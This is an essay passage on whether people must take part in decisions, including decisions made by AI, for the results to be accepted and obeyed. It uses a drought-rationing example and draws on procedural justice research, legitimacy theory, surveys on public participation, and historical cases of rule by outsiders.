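# Whether people must take part in decisions for the results to be accepted and obeyed, including decisions made by AI

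## The argument from acceptance and what it assumes

One argument for keeping people involved in collective decisions, the argument from acceptance, is that people accept, obey and sustain outcomes they helped to shape, so outcomes that someone else chose for them will meet resistance or fail to last. That someone may be a king, a ministry, a panel of experts or, now, an artificial intelligence (AI). The argument concerns participation only as a means to acceptance, so it does not settle whether human agency, the capacity of people to run their own affairs, has worth of its own. Whether the argument is correct depends on how people behave when others decide for them.

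Imagine a town in a long drought, where farms and houses draw on the same groundwater. An AI system with good data on rainfall, soils and wells works out a rationing rule that would leave more water in the ground, and let farms lose less of their harvest, than the rule the residents would have written. The council can adopt the AI's rule right away, or it can hold meetings where the residents argue and settle on a somewhat worse one. The meetings would be a waste of time if everybody obeyed whatever the council announced. But pumping too much is hard to detect, especially from underground, so water regulators often rely largely on voluntary compliance, as Hamm, PytlikZillig and colleagues (2013) note in *Trust and Intention to Comply with a Water Allocation Decision*. The council therefore has to ask whether the residents will follow the better rule.

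### Five premises

The case for calling the meetings needs five claims.

1. Taking part in a decision raises people's acceptance of it.
2. Acceptance raises compliance.
3. Good results depend on willing compliance, the kind that would continue if nobody were watching or punishing.
4. No cheaper substitute does the same work as taking part.
5. All of this stays true when an AI makes the decisions.

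Participation here means having some real chance of changing the decision. A resident who may speak at a meeting before the council passes the AI's rule unaltered has only voice, which is much easier to provide. If voice alone brought as much acceptance as influence, the council could gain that acceptance by holding one meeting and changing nothing.

Hamm and colleagues tested this on a small scale by asking 86 students to imagine they were irrigating farmers whose regulator was about to cut their water. Some students wrote what they would say to the regulator at a town hall meeting, and the rest wrote what they would say to friends in a coffeehouse. The researchers expected the town hall group to see the regulator as fairer, but found no difference. This is weak evidence against the effect of having a say, since the students had no crops to lose and could not change anything.

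Acceptance is the willingness to live with a decision and not work against it, even if one dislikes it. Compliance is doing what the rule requires, for whatever reason. Either can occur without the other. A farmer who hates a water ration may keep to it because the neighbours are watching, and one who thinks it fair may break it by forgetting to close a valve at night. The German sociologist Max Weber, whose work is the source of most modern discussion of the subject, recognised this difference. Eyal and Fu (2025), in *The Work of Legitimacy*, cite his caveat that people may pretend to be loyal because it benefits them, or submit because they are weak and see no acceptable alternative.

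Eyal and Fu also accuse the psychologist Tom Tyler, whose research is the main support for the link between fair procedure and obedience, of circular reasoning. Tyler describes legitimacy as a property that leads people to believe an authority is appropriate, proper and just, and he explains that belief by their experience of fairness. Eyal and Fu think this amounts to saying that people find a system legitimate when they find it legitimate. The argument from acceptance risks a similar circularity. If a researcher infers acceptance from the fact that people obey, then "acceptance raises compliance" is true by definition and no evidence could count against it. Acceptance and compliance therefore need separate measurements, and compliance is harder to measure. In the student experiment, trust in the regulator correlated at 0.34 with the stated intention to obey an expected cut. This is a modest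 link between two answers on one questionnaire, and it does not show whether farmers would turn off their pumps.

### Belief in a right to rule, and the right itself

People who write about acceptance often discuss legitimacy instead, and that word has two senses. Weber's sense is perceived legitimacy, people's belief that an authority has the right to decide and ought to be obeyed. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* (2010), he thought it mattered to social science because faith in an order produces more stable patterns of behavior than self-interest or habit does. People may have that faith because the order is old, because they are devoted to its ruler, or because they trust that it is legal.

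Normative legitimacy, the sense philosophers use, means that an authority in fact has the right to rule, whatever anyone believes. The legal philosopher Joseph Raz, for instance, holds that an authority is normally legitimate when the people under it would act better on the reasons they already have by following its directives than by deciding for themselves. An authority that people simply obey is effective, or de facto, but may lack the right to rule.

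The water rule shows that a rule can be legitimate without people believing it is. On Raz's test, the AI's rule has a fair claim to bind the residents, since following it would help them save their wells and crops, which they already have reason to do. They might all still think it an outrage. Conversely, a town may revere a council that is ruining it. The political theorist David Beetham objected to Weber that power is legitimate when it can be justified in terms of people's beliefs, not merely when people believe in its legitimacy. Beetham's correction suggests where belief in legitimacy might come from and why some of these beliefs might be sturdier than others. Still, the argument from acceptance needs only perceived legitimacy, because it predicts what people will do, and a mistaken belief in the council's right to rule supports that prediction as well as a true one.

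### How acceptance could improve outcomes

Acceptance could do good by way of better behaviour, of political stability, and of the plain unpleasantness of living under decisions that feel imposed.

Behaviour is the most obvious of these. Tyler and Mentovich (2023), in *Mechanisms of Legal Effect*, argue that threats work where the authorities can watch people and fail where they cannot. Airlines can enforce a smoking ban because a smoke detector or a flight attendant will notice, but authorities cannot easily observe overeating, unsafe sex or social distancing. Tyler and Mentovich add that punishment can crowd out the motives people already had, so that surveillance creates the need for more surveillance. What authorities can observe also depends on their equipment. Pumping from a private well at night is hard to detect, but a tamper-proof meter would change that.

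*The California Drought* (Agras, Jacob and Lebedeck, 1980) compared three cities in the San Francisco Bay area during the drought of 1976 to 1978 and found that water use fell significantly whether or not a city introduced fines. People will evidently save water without the threat of a penalty, but the study did not test whether residents who wrote the rules save more than residents who merely received them. *Collective Restraint in Social Dilemmas* (Tyler and Degoey, 1995), on the 1991 California water shortage, comes closer to that question. It found that people more readily supported conservation authorities that used fair procedures.

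People may disobey rules because the rules do not meet their needs, rather than because they had no part in making them. Brewer, Sakthivadivel and Raju (1997), in *Water Distribution Rules and Water Distribution Performance*, argue from the Tambraparani irrigation system in southern India that when rules do not match the service farmers want, farmers subvert them to get the water they require, and performance, fairness and cost all suffer. Consultation is one way to learn what farmers need, but on this account they would also follow a suitable rule written by an AI that already knew their needs, even if they took no part in the decision.

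Stability concerns whether the rule survives. Residents who resent a ration can vote out the council, sue, or wear the officials down. The legal scholar Gilad Abiri makes this the central worry about AI. In *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, Abiri (2026) argues that even a perfectly benevolent AI could face a full-blown crisis of legitimacy, because people ask by what right a system decides as well as how well it performs. The main precedent is social media, which greatly widened access to speech but met a revolt over who had put a handful of firms in charge. I think this precedent both hurts and helps those who defend a system by its good results, because the firms faced new regulation and the threat of users leaving, yet the public kept using the platforms while complaining about them.

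 Acceptance can be low for years before anything breaks.

Participation might even make a town less stable. Thomas Hobbes thought democracy inferior to monarchy because politicians win support through divisive appeals, which breeds dissension, and a bitter series of water meetings could have the same effect. It is also unclear whose acceptance a regime needs to survive. Eyal and Fu report the sociologist Ivan Szelenyi's reading of Weber, in which the belief that matters is that of the staff who carry out commands, while the masses often obey out of helplessness. If so, a ruler needs the support of the engineers and inspectors and can neglect everyone else. If AI took over the staff's work, the ruler could neglect them too, which is part of what some writers fear when they warn of gradual disempowerment.

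The remaining benefit exists even if everyone obeys. Suppose the residents keep to the AI's water ration without protest but hate it. The aquifer recovers and the council is safe, but people are living worse than they would under a rule they felt was theirs. Anyone who cares about welfare should count this loss. It lasts only as long as people mind the rule or still want a say they do not have, so residents who are glad to be rid of the meetings do not suffer it.

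### A small model

The psychologist Norman Maier observed in *Assets and Liabilities in Group Problem Solving* (1967) that a poorer solution with good acceptance can be more effective than a better one without it. People who have worked on a problem together feel responsible for making the solution work, and they understand it because they saw the alternatives and know why the group dropped them.

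One can put this as a formula. Let *q* be the quality of a rule, meaning what it would achieve if everybody followed it, *c* the share of people who do follow it, and *k* the cost of consulting them. The value the rule realises is then

*V* = *q* × *c* − *k*

These numbers are illustrative and don't come from a study. Suppose the AI's rule would be worth 100 if everyone followed it, but only 60% of residents comply when it is imposed on the town. Its realised value is 60. The rule from the meetings would be worth only 85, but 80% follow it, so its realised value is 68. Ignoring the time and money spent on the meetings, the worse rule produces 8 more in value. The imposed rule would produce more if over 68% of residents complied with it.

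Consultation lowers that threshold if the meetings use up some of the value the shared rule produces. If they use up 3 units, the shared rule yields 65, and the AI's rule needs only a little over 65% compliance to beat it. If they use up more than 8, the AI's rule wins even at 60%. Resentment raises the threshold. If living under an imposed rule reduces the residents' welfare by 8 units, the AI's rule needs 76% compliance to match the shared rule, assuming the meetings use up nothing. How long a rule lasts can matter more than either. With 75% compliance, the imposed rule yields 75 units a year, against 68 for the shared rule. But if the residents throw it out after eight years of a ten-year drought and don't replace it, it yields 600 units in total, while the shared rule yields 680 over the full ten years.

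Maier's work also explains why the shared rule might be worth 85 and not 100. In small groups without a leader, he and a colleague counted the favourable and unfavourable comments on each proposal. The first proposal with 15 more favourable than unfavourable comments became the group's choice about 85% of the time, regardless of its quality, and better ideas that came later had little chance. Groups also take longer than individuals to decide, a burden economists call decision costs. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Democracy*, James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock's *The Calculus of Consent* holds that these costs grow extremely large as a group approaches a requirement of unanimity. Maier did not think the loss of quality was inevitable, since a group holds more information than any of its members and a skilled leader can draw it out. The group's advantage is smaller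 when an AI already has that information.

The formula multiplies quality by compliance, which assumes that each extra person who obeys adds the same amount, and that may not be true for water. A shared well may run dry once too many people cheat, so a difference of a few percentage points in compliance could decide whether it lasts. Or five large farms may do most of the pumping, in which case the council needs those five to comply and can tolerate a good deal of discontent among the rest.

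As AI systems get better at writing rules, *q* grows for the imposed rule and the case for the meetings weakens. An experiment at Google DeepMind gives an idea of how much. In *Using deep reinforcement learning to promote sustainable human behaviour*, Koster, Pîslar and colleagues (2024) had groups of four people play a game with a common pool. In each round a "manager" handed out units from the pool, and each player chose how many to return and kept the rest. Returned units grew by 40%. The researchers first trained neural networks to imitate human players, then trained an AI to share out the pool among these simulated players to maximise what they took home over the whole game. With real people, the AI's rule produced a surplus about 150% greater than under the best simple rule the researchers had designed by hand. It gave more equally when the pool was full, and cut off players who returned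 nothing, but only for a few rounds.

If a rule that much better were imposed on the town, worth 212.5 against 85 for the residents' own rule, it would do better once 32% of residents followed it. This comparison favors the AI, because the surplus in the game already reflects how people responded and so mixes quality with compliance. The players also could not cheat unseen.

The researchers studied the AI's policy and wrote a similar but simpler one that they could explain. Under it, shares depend on what a player returned last time until the pool is almost full, and then become equal. This rule did as well as the AI in one experiment and slightly worse than a retrained AI in another. Players clearly preferred it, found it fairer and easier to understand, and would rather have played under it again. Yet they had not helped write either rule, and could not vote or talk to one another. Here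 an explanation seems to have produced the goodwill that, according to the argument from acceptance, comes from participation, at least among strangers playing online for half an hour or less.

### Who needs the argument

Some philosophers judge political procedures only by their results. Classical utilitarians must, because they hold that only welfare ultimately matters. Richard Arneson does so because he thinks power over other people must be justified in terms of those people's interests or rights, so only the quality of outcomes can justify any way of sharing power. An appeal to the dignity of self-government won't persuade these philosophers. The *Democracy* entry of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes better laws and better characters as the instrumental benefits commonly claimed for democracy, and a sufficiently capable AI could directly undermine the claim about laws.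 Acceptance gives these philosophers a different reason to keep people involved, which would hold even if the AI always wrote the better rule.

The argument from acceptance makes the case for participation depend on the facts. In the example above, a finding that imposed rules get 70% compliance would force someone who relies on this argument to reverse their verdict and exclude the residents. Someone who thinks self-government is valuable in itself could still include them.

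Critics of the argument from acceptance reject different assumptions in it. Some think a good outcome earns acceptance by itself, so taking part adds little. Others think there are easier ways to produce acceptance than giving people real influence. Advocates of enforcement through software deny that good results depend on willing compliance. A fourth group thinks consent stops mattering once people can no longer resist, so the argument would no longer hold under AI rule.

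## The case that fair procedures win willing obedience

People who lose a lawsuit, pay a fine or get less water than they wanted have a reason to resist. Some researchers in psychology and law argue that many of them will accept the result anyway if they think the authority reached it fairly. These researchers study procedural justice, the perceived fairness of how an authority makes decisions and treats people, as distinct from what it decides. Their work bears directly on whether people who accept an authority then obey it, and less clearly on whether people need to take part in its decisions.

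People care a great deal about procedure, as officials in New Jersey found in the 1980s. To relieve crowded civil courts, the state sent car-accident claims worth up to $15,000 to a short, informal arbitration hearing whose verdict either side could refuse. Officials expected cases to close sooner, but they took longer. MacCoun (2005), in *Voice, Control, and Belonging*, explains that few of these cases would have gone to trial anyway, so the hearings mostly replaced private settlements, which fell from 92% of cases to 45%. In a survey of the litigants, the most common motive was to tell their side of the story, which both plaintiffs and defendants rated above winning or saving money.

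### Control over the process

The psychologist John Thibaut and the law professor Laurens Walker began this research in the 1970s and published it in *Procedural Justice* (1975). They compared four procedures by how much control each leaves to the people in dispute. They distinguished decision control, the power to shape the final outcome directly, from process control, the power to influence which evidence and arguments the decider hears. The drought-stricken town could use any of the four procedures.

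| Procedure | Who controls the process | Who controls the decision | In the town |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bargaining | The parties | The parties | Farmers agree on a ration among themselves |
| Mediation | The parties and a third party | The parties | Farmers agree with a mediator's help |
| Adversary hearing | The parties | A third party | Farmers argue their cases and the AI decides |
| Inquiry | A third party | A third party | The AI gathers the data and decides |

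Thibaut and Walker described to American students several ways of settling a conflict, leaving out words such as "lawyer" and "judge", and asked which was fairest. A strong majority chose the adversary hearing. Later researchers found the same preference in European countries whose courts rely on inquiry, so familiarity alone does not seem to explain it. In Asian countries, people divided their support between the adversary hearing and mediation.

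Thibaut and Walker argued that people have this preference because they care about outcomes. People who cannot settle a dispute themselves need an outsider to decide it, and their best remaining protection is control over the case they present. Thibaut and Walker recommended adversary hearings for conflicts between interests but inquiry for conflicts over truth, though MacCoun doubts that the two can be separated in practice. The water ration involves both a question of fact, how fast the aquifer refills, and a conflict between interests over who should give up water.

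On this account, a hearing matters because it can change the result. If the town's AI had fixed the ration before the hearing, the farmers could not protect their interests by arguing and would have no reason to think the hearing fair. Thibaut and Walker's theory therefore supports participation, not just voice. Later researchers moved away from this theory.

### Being heard as a sign of standing

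One reason for the change was that people seemed to value a hearing even when they did not need it for protection. In a 1983 experiment, *Decision Control and Process Control Effect Procedural Fairness*, researchers put 119 students into what looked like a conflict with other students. They varied how much control the students had over the content of the hearing and whether the decision was binding. Students judged the procedure fairer when they had more control, whether or not the decision was binding. If they had valued control only as a way to get a better outcome, they should have cared less about it when they could refuse a bad decision.

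Judges in Chicago's traffic court often dismissed the case of anyone who turned up in person, because they considered coming to court punishment enough. Tom Tyler found that these drivers were angry, even though they paid no fine and had no record. He explains in *Obeying the Law in America* (2001) that they had wanted to present their evidence and get a ruling on the ticket.

E. Allan Lind and Tyler proposed in 1988 that people care about procedures because they care about their place in a group, a theory known as the group-value or relational account. A judge who refuses to hear a driver out shows that the driver doesn't count as a full member of the community, even if the driver goes home without a fine. According to *Procedural Context and Culture* (Lind, Tyler and Huo, 1997), a procedure seems fair when people feel that the authority recognises their status, trust in its benevolence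 and see it as neutral. Huo, Smith and colleagues (1996) argue that such an authority can settle a conflict and hold a group together even if people gain nothing from the settlement.

Huo and colleagues add that how much such treatment matters depends on how strongly people identify with the group that gives the authority its power. Smith and four colleagues (1998) tested this on students at the University of California, Berkeley. An experimenter treated the students disrespectfully while wearing a sweater from either Berkeley or its rival, Stanford. The students' self-esteem fell only when the experimenter wore the Berkeley sweater. Tyler and Mentovich conclude that without a shared identity, the effects of fair procedure are likely to be weaker or absent.

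People probably value fair procedures partly for the outcomes they expect, as well as for the reasons the relational account gives. *The Role of Resource and Relational Concerns for Procedural Justice* reports a study in which Salvadorans rated their government and a procedure for seeking redress when someone violated their rights. Trust, neutrality and standing made both seem fairer, partly because people took them as signs of respect and partly because people expected them to lead to better results.

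### From fair treatment to obedience

Tyler extended the theory from how people feel about a hearing to whether they obey the law. The chain begins with four elements of fair procedure:

- Voice is the chance to state one's view before the authority decides.
- Neutrality means that the authority goes by facts and applies the same rules to everyone.
- Respect means courtesy, and regard for people's rights.
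- Trust is the belief that the authority is sincere, cares about people's needs and has considered what they said.

People who see these qualities in an authority come to think it legitimate, which for Tyler includes having confidence in it. They then obey its rules without supervision and help it in other ways, such as by reporting crimes.

Tyler tested the chain in Chicago, in the study behind his book *Why People Obey the Law* (1990). Hamilton (1991) describes the design in *Understanding Legal Compliance*. In the spring of 1984, interviewers spoke by telephone with a random sample of 1,575 residents for about 25 minutes each. A year later they interviewed 804 of them again. The second interview let Tyler follow how people's view of the law changed after contact with the police or the courts, since no researcher could ethically arrange such contact as an experiment. The analyses of these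 contacts used only people with a personal stake in them, 652 in the first wave and 291 in the second.

Tyler measured compliance by asking people how often they broke six laws. Hertogh (2015), in *What Moves Joe Driver?*, lists the offences as disturbing the neighbours with noise, littering, driving drunk, speeding, stealing cheap items from shops and parking illegally. Tyler also asked about the risk of punishment, the opinions of friends and the person's own moral views. The weakness of this method was that it relied on people answering honestly. In the first wave, all 1,575 people denied ever stealing from a shop, so for the second wave Tyler added more answer options near the "never" end of the scale.

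In a later summary, Tyler ranked personal morality as the strongest influence on compliance, followed by legitimacy and then the risk of punishment. Hertogh reports that Tyler found no significant effect from the risk of punishment. In an interview for *Common Law S4 Ep 4*, a podcast episode from the University of Virginia School of Law, Tyler made the more modest claim that legitimacy is as important as the fear of being caught. In all three accounts, legitimacy matters at least as much as fear of punishment.

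Morality ranks first among the motives for obeying, so residents of the town who think it wrong to drain a neighbour's well may keep to a ration whoever wrote it. Fair procedure would then have less to add. Tyler concentrated on legitimacy because, as Hamilton explains, authorities can change it more easily than they can change people's morals. Tyler also thought that fair procedures lead people to see a decision as closer to their own values, so legitimacy and morality may not be entirely separate motives.

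Sunshine and Tyler (2003), in *The Role of Procedural Justice and Legitimacy in Shaping Public Support*, repeated the comparison in New York. In 2001 they mailed a questionnaire to registered voters and got 586 back (a 22% response rate). In the summer of 2002 they interviewed 1,653 residents by telephone (a 64% response rate). They asked about everyday rules, such as those on parking, litter and speeding, about willingness to help the police, and about "empowerment", meaning how much discretion people would give the police. The table shows how strongly legitimacy and the perceived risk of punishment predicted each answer.

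| Year and answer | Legitimacy | Risk of punishment | Variation that all factors accounted for |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2001, compliance | 0.22 | 0.18 | 9% |
| 2001, cooperation | 0.30 | no effect | 14% |
| 2001, empowerment | 0.40 | no effect | 40% |
| 2002, compliance | 0.14 | 0.06 | 8% |
| 2002, cooperation | 0.26 | 0.16 | 16% |
| 2002, empowerment | 0.35 | 0.07 | 22% |

A coefficient of 0.22 means that, among people alike on the other factors, someone one standard deviation higher on legitimacy scored on average 0.22 standard deviations higher on compliance. Legitimacy has the largest coefficient in every row, but only by a small margin for compliance in 2001, and compliance is the outcome that matters most for the water ration. Even with age, income and education added, the factors explained less than 10% of the differences in compliance. Legitimacy was a much better predictor of whether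 people would grant the police more power.

The link between procedural fairness and legitimacy looked stronger. Perceived procedural fairness was the best predictor of legitimacy in both years, with coefficients of 0.62 and 0.35, ahead of police performance and of how fairly the police distributed their services. It was also the best predictor among white, African American and Hispanic respondents taken separately. People still cared about procedure after the attacks of September 2001, which fell between the two surveys, although one might expect frightened people to care more about results.

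Some of this strength may come from how the survey questions were worded. The 2001 legitimacy scale included a question on whether the police protected people's basic rights, and the fairness scale included one on whether the police respected people's rights. Anyone who says yes to one will probably say yes to the other. The legitimacy scale also included an item on whether it would be difficult to break the law and keep one's self-respect, which is close to a question about whether the person obeys the law. Eyal and Fu's charge of circularity has some merit here, since the scales for the cause and the effect partly overlap.

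### Why acceptance is meant to be cheaper

Tyler said on the podcast that he came to the subject because people were ignoring judges' orders. He wanted people to accept decisions, not merely comply with them, because he sees deterrence as suppression that an authority must keep paying for. If people obeyed because they thought the law was legitimate, a city could eventually shrink its police force and spend the money on something else.

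Tyler, Goff and MacCoun (2015), in *The Impact of Psychological Science on Policing in the United States*, accept that deterrence can work. But they argue that authorities can rarely afford enough surveillance to make people feel a real risk of being caught, especially for common offences such as underage drinking or illegal copying. The saving from willing obedience therefore depends on surveillance staying expensive.

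Tyler also argues against deterrence on the grounds that its effects are small. He cites a review by MacCoun in which beliefs about the chance of being caught accounted for only about 5% of the variation in drug use. But legitimacy's effects look small too, since everything Sunshine and Tyler measured in New York, including legitimacy, accounted for only 8% or 9% of the variation in compliance. The better argument for legitimacy is that its effects may last. Tyler cites a 1997 study by Paternoster and colleagues in which people who felt the police had treated them fairly were more likely to obey the law over the next six months, when officers were mostly not there to watch them.

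There is also some evidence from decisions with money at stake. MacCoun describes research on litigants in nine American states who could accept an arbitration award or refuse it and go to trial. Their choice was more closely linked to how fair they thought the procedure was (a path coefficient of 0.47) than to the size of the award (0.20). They had more to lose than survey respondents do, but ending a lawsuit is easier than keeping to a water ration for years.

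Fair treatment is also practical, because the police control how they speak to people but only some of the causes of crime. Training officers costs money, as the course Tyler helped to design for the Chicago police took three eight-hour days, but it is probably cheaper than putting a patrol car on every corner. Hamilton doubts that fair treatment can make up for severe hardship. She points out that revolutionary leaders rally people against unjust shares more than against unjust procedures, and that a government whose citizens are short of potatoes may gain little by letting them speak freely about the shortage.

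### What this offers participation

Voice is one of the theory's four elements, and it requires only that people can speak and believe that someone considered what they said. In the first New York survey, two of the twenty questions on procedural fairness concerned voice. One was whether the police let people express their views before deciding, and the other was whether they considered people's opinions. None of the twenty covered whether anyone's opinion had changed what the police did. MacCoun notes that researchers have studied process control much more than decision control, perhaps because many institutions leave little room for decision control.

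Tyler and his colleagues sometimes go further. Tyler and Mentovich want the people a smoking ban would affect to help discuss whether to have one and what it should require. They also report a study in which people preferred health plans with a wider choice of doctors, even when those plans cost more or offered a shorter life on average. These people wanted control itself, which courtesy would not give them. But a discussion may not change the decision, and a person's choice of doctor is private and doesn't bind anyone else.

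One of the New York results suggests that people who trust an authority may be content to leave decisions to it. The empowerment scale in 2002 included the statement that residents should be "equal partners with the police" in deciding how to fight crime, and Sunshine and Tyler counted agreement as a refusal to empower the police. People who thought the police legitimate scored higher on the scale as a whole. The scale combined six answers, so this result does not show how legitimacy affected answers to that statement.

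Now suppose that the town's AI invites every household to describe its needs. It applies one formula to everybody, answers politely, and explains to each farmer how it weighed the request and why it could not grant more water. Nobody can change the formula or outvote the AI. On Tyler's theory, the residents should see this system as legitimate and keep to the ration at night, perhaps more readily than they would obey a quarrelsome council that favours its friends. If this treatment won the AI the same 80% compliance that the residents' own rule had in the earlier illustration, its better rule would produce a value of 80, against 68 for theirs. The theory would then give the council a reason to build a considerate AI but no reason to share power.

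Even if the theory is right, the prediction could fail. Trust is a belief about motives, and residents may doubt that a machine has any, however sincere it sounds. They may also not see the AI as one of their own. If respect counts only when it comes from an authority that represents one's own group, an AI run by a distant company might be like the experimenter in the Stanford sweater. An AI that acts for the town under a mandate from its own council has a better chance. On Thibaut and Walker's older account, politeness would not help much, because farmers who cannot influence the ration have no protection against a bad one. MacCoun worries that people's taste for voice and respect leaves them open to manipulation. Later experiments on voice without influence examined that possibility directly.

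### Evidence from correlations

The theory's main weakness, as Tyler first tested it, is that it relied on correlations between fair treatment and obedience. Sunshine and Tyler acknowledge that their data come from single points in time, that obeying the law might lead people to see the police as fair, and that only experiments could settle which causes which. For example, a habitual speeder collects tickets and comes to resent the officers who write them, while a careful driver rarely meets an officer and has no grievance. Temperament could also explain both the opinion and the obedience, since someone raised to respect authority will tend to think well of the police and to park legally. Sunshine and Tyler also measured what people thought of the police, not how the police behaved.

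Tyler's second wave of interviews in Chicago helps to show cause, because a change in opinion that comes before a change in behaviour is better evidence than two answers given on the same day. It does not settle the question, though. Hamilton warns that Tyler's causal models are "theories, not facts", since several different models may fit the same data. Hamilton also says that the results from the repeated interviews most need replication because they rest on the smallest samples. MacCoun adds that unreliable measurement can distort even analyses of repeated interviews. Thibaut and Walker did run experiments, but mostly on students reacting to simulated disputes, which did not test whether people obey the law.

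What people say about their own obedience may also differ from what they do. Hertogh compared the accounts of 1,182 Dutch traffic offenders with evidence of their behaviour. Their accounts largely confirmed Tyler's findings, but the evidence of their behaviour differed from those findings in important ways. A firmer test would change how an authority treats some randomly chosen people and then record what they do, as later trials have tried to do.

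## The case that good results are enough

A defender of the AI's water rule can argue, without relying on courteous hearings, that people put up with whoever solves their problems. On this view, the residents will keep to the ration once they see that it saves their wells. If so, taking part in the decision adds little to acceptance, and the argument from acceptance fails at its first premise.

### Government by the people and for the people

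Much of the debate uses the political scientist Fritz Scharpf's terms input legitimacy and output legitimacy, which he bases on Abraham Lincoln's phrase about government by the people and for the people in *Interdependence and Democratic Legitimation* (Scharpf 1998). Input legitimacy is government by the people, in which citizens have reason to obey because the laws express their own preferences. Output legitimacy is government for the people, in which they have reason to obey because the laws serve their common interest and solve problems, such as a falling aquifer, that individuals, markets and voluntary cooperation cannot.

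Output legitimacy requires more than competence, because rulers who can solve problems can also abuse their power. Its supporters have therefore favoured courts, bills of rights and independent agencies. Scharpf (2003), in *Problem-Solving Effectiveness and Democratic Accountability in the EU*, points out that each safeguard adds someone who can block a decision, so safeguards also slow government down. An AI with no interests of its own would be attractive because it would seem to need fewer safeguards.

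Scharpf's main example is the European Union. Voters had little direct control over its institutions, yet for decades hardly anyone questioned their authority. He thinks this was because most people did not see its policies on trade and product standards as a threat to anything they cared strongly about. He argues that the greater the interests a policy might harm, the more legitimacy it needs. A farmer who accepts a rule on product labels may still object to losing a third of his water, so the EU's record is only weak evidence that people would accept water rationing in the same way. Scharpf does not believe that good performance can fully make up for a lack of participation.

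### People who would rather not take part

In *Stealth Democracy* (2002), the political scientists John Hibbing and Elizabeth Theiss-Morse argue that the last thing most Americans want is a bigger part in political decisions. In their view, people want a democracy that works like a stealth bomber, which everyone knows exists but which rarely shows up on radar. People dislike politics, but they dislike it even more when decision-makers use their position to get rich. When they call for more power for ordinary citizens, they mostly want to stop politicians from taking advantage of them.

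Hibbing and Theiss-Morse held focus groups in 1997 and ran a national survey in 1998. *The Perils of Voice and The Desire for Stealth Democracy* (Theiss-Morse, 2002) gives the main results. Of those surveyed, 86% agreed that elected officials would help the country more if they stopped talking and acted, and 60% agreed that compromise is really selling out one's principles. Nearly a third thought government would run better if successful business people made the decisions, and a similar share would have left decisions to "non-elected, independent experts rather than politicians or the people". Nearly half agreed with at least one of these two proposals.

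Theiss-Morse traces these views to a belief that everybody already agrees. In the survey, 80% thought that Americans widely agreed on the country's most important problem, but only 6.5% of them gave the most common answer, crime. If people all want the same things, governing is a matter of management, and debate looks like bickering or the work of special interests. This explanation both supports and weakens the case. Someone who wants experts to decide because they assume the experts will share their goals may change their mind if they learn that the experts don't.

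Hibbing and Theiss-Morse also ran an experiment in which the decision-maker stood to gain from the result. People who had told the decision-maker what they wanted were much more upset with the outcome and the process than those who had not been able to speak. Theiss-Morse contrasts this with Tyler's evidence from courts, where people assume that the judge has nothing to gain. On this view, it matters more that the decision-maker has no selfish interest than that people have a hearing.

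Many critics reply that people are avoiding only the kind of politics now on offer. Neblo, Esterling and colleagues (2010), in *Who Wants To Deliberate*, asked two large national samples whether they would like to take part in discussions of policy, and invited some people to a real session with their member of Congress. Interest was much wider than the stealth thesis would suggest. It was highest among people who were least likely to take part in ordinary party politics, and who were attracted to the sessions as an alternative to it.

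Hibbing and Theiss-Morse had rejected this reply in advance. They argued that people dislike reaching decisions openly with those who disagree, so no reform will make them enjoy it. Interest in one session with a member of Congress does not show that people would come to water meetings every month for years. Some of the same critics, Neblo, Esterling and Lazer (2026), now doubt that the evidence justifies scaling up recent local projects, because one in California may not survive a change of administration, and one in Bowling Green, which drew nearly 8,000 residents, has trouble over who controls the agenda.

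Polls do not settle the matter, because the answers depend on which group the question contrasts with the people. In December 2025, YouGov (2025) found that 61% of Americans completely or mostly agreed that the people, "not experts or elites", should make most political decisions. But respondents may have agreed because they distrusted elites, without much wanting the people to decide, just as those who agreed with the 1998 statement about experts may have distrusted politicians without much wanting experts to decide.

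Even if Hibbing and Theiss-Morse are right, their respondents still wanted to be able to step in on the rare occasions when they cared strongly about an issue. An AI that the town seldom overruled would satisfy them, as long as the town kept the power to overrule it.

### Rulers from outside

Rule by outsiders is a harder test of the idea that results are enough. Horne, Ben-Nun Bloom and colleagues (2016), in *The Legitimacy of Alien Rulers*, note that little evidence supports the common assumption that people reject such rulers. In *Alien Rule* (2013), the sociologist Michael Hechter argues that alien rule becomes legitimate to the degree that it is effective and fair. Effective rulers provide a growing economy and plenty of public goods that suit the local culture, and fair rulers follow procedural justice. Hechter therefore requires fair procedures as well as good results, but he does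 not require participation.

Consuls from the leading families governed medieval Genoa, and by 1190 rivalry over the office had led to violence. The next year the Genoese tried a podestà, a salaried magistrate from another city, and in the following decades this became their normal form of government. A podestà usually served for a year and brought his own judges and soldiers. Italian cities typically forbade him to trade or form close ties with local families, and officials examined his conduct before he left. The economist Avner Greif argues that the system worked because a podestà had enough force to help defeat any clan that attacked another, but not enough to seize the city.

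Genoa's podestà, an outsider hired to govern the city, kept the clans apart without disarming them. In 1257 a popular revolt gave power to a Genoese, Guglielmo Boccanegra, and in 1270 two men from the Doria and Spinola families took control as captains. The case gives some support to the idea that people will accept a neutral stranger for the peace he brings. But the leading citizens hired the podestà, set his pay and could replace him after a year, so they also had a good deal of input.

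The Chinese Maritime Customs Service lasted longer, and the people under it had less choice. In 1853 rebels seized the Chinese city at Shanghai, and customs collection there broke down. The next year the British, French and American consuls arranged for foreign inspectors to collect the duties for the Chinese government. The service spread to other ports. *Britain’s Imperial Cornerstone in China* describes how this British-dominated body also came to run lighthouses, harbours, quarantine, patrols against pirates and a postal service. Robert Hart, who headed it from 1863 to 1911, insisted that his foreign staff were servants of the Chinese state. The imperial court valued them because they sent it large, dependable revenues.

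It is hard to tell how much of this was acceptance, because the service grew out of China's defeat in the Opium Wars, and a court that wanted to abolish it would have had to face the foreign powers that protected it. The support that counted also came from the court, not from merchants or the wider public. After the revolution of 1911, the foreign head of the service took custody of the revenue to pay foreign creditors, and Chinese nationalists resented this as a mark of subjection. The Nationalist government won back control of tariffs from 1928 and hired fewer foreigners. Japan's invasion then split the service, and the Communist victory in 1949 ended it on the mainland. None of these changes came from a decline in how well the inspectors collected duties.

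In Korea the rejection came sooner. Japan annexed the country in 1910 and built railways, schools and industry, but in the spring of 1919 hundreds of thousands of Koreans, possibly more, marched for independence, and Japanese forces killed many of them. Japan also ruled Taiwan, where early armed resistance was fierce but later nationalist opposition was weaker than in Korea. Taiwan had been a province of the Chinese empire, whereas Japan had abolished a Korean kingdom with its own ruling class. Japan also governed Korea through military police for the first decade and suppressed the Korean press. Hechter can plausibly explain the revolt by saying that this rule was unfair. But that explanation implies that economic development was not enough to make people accept foreign rule, and that who had ruled before mattered too.

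### Influence as a means to better results

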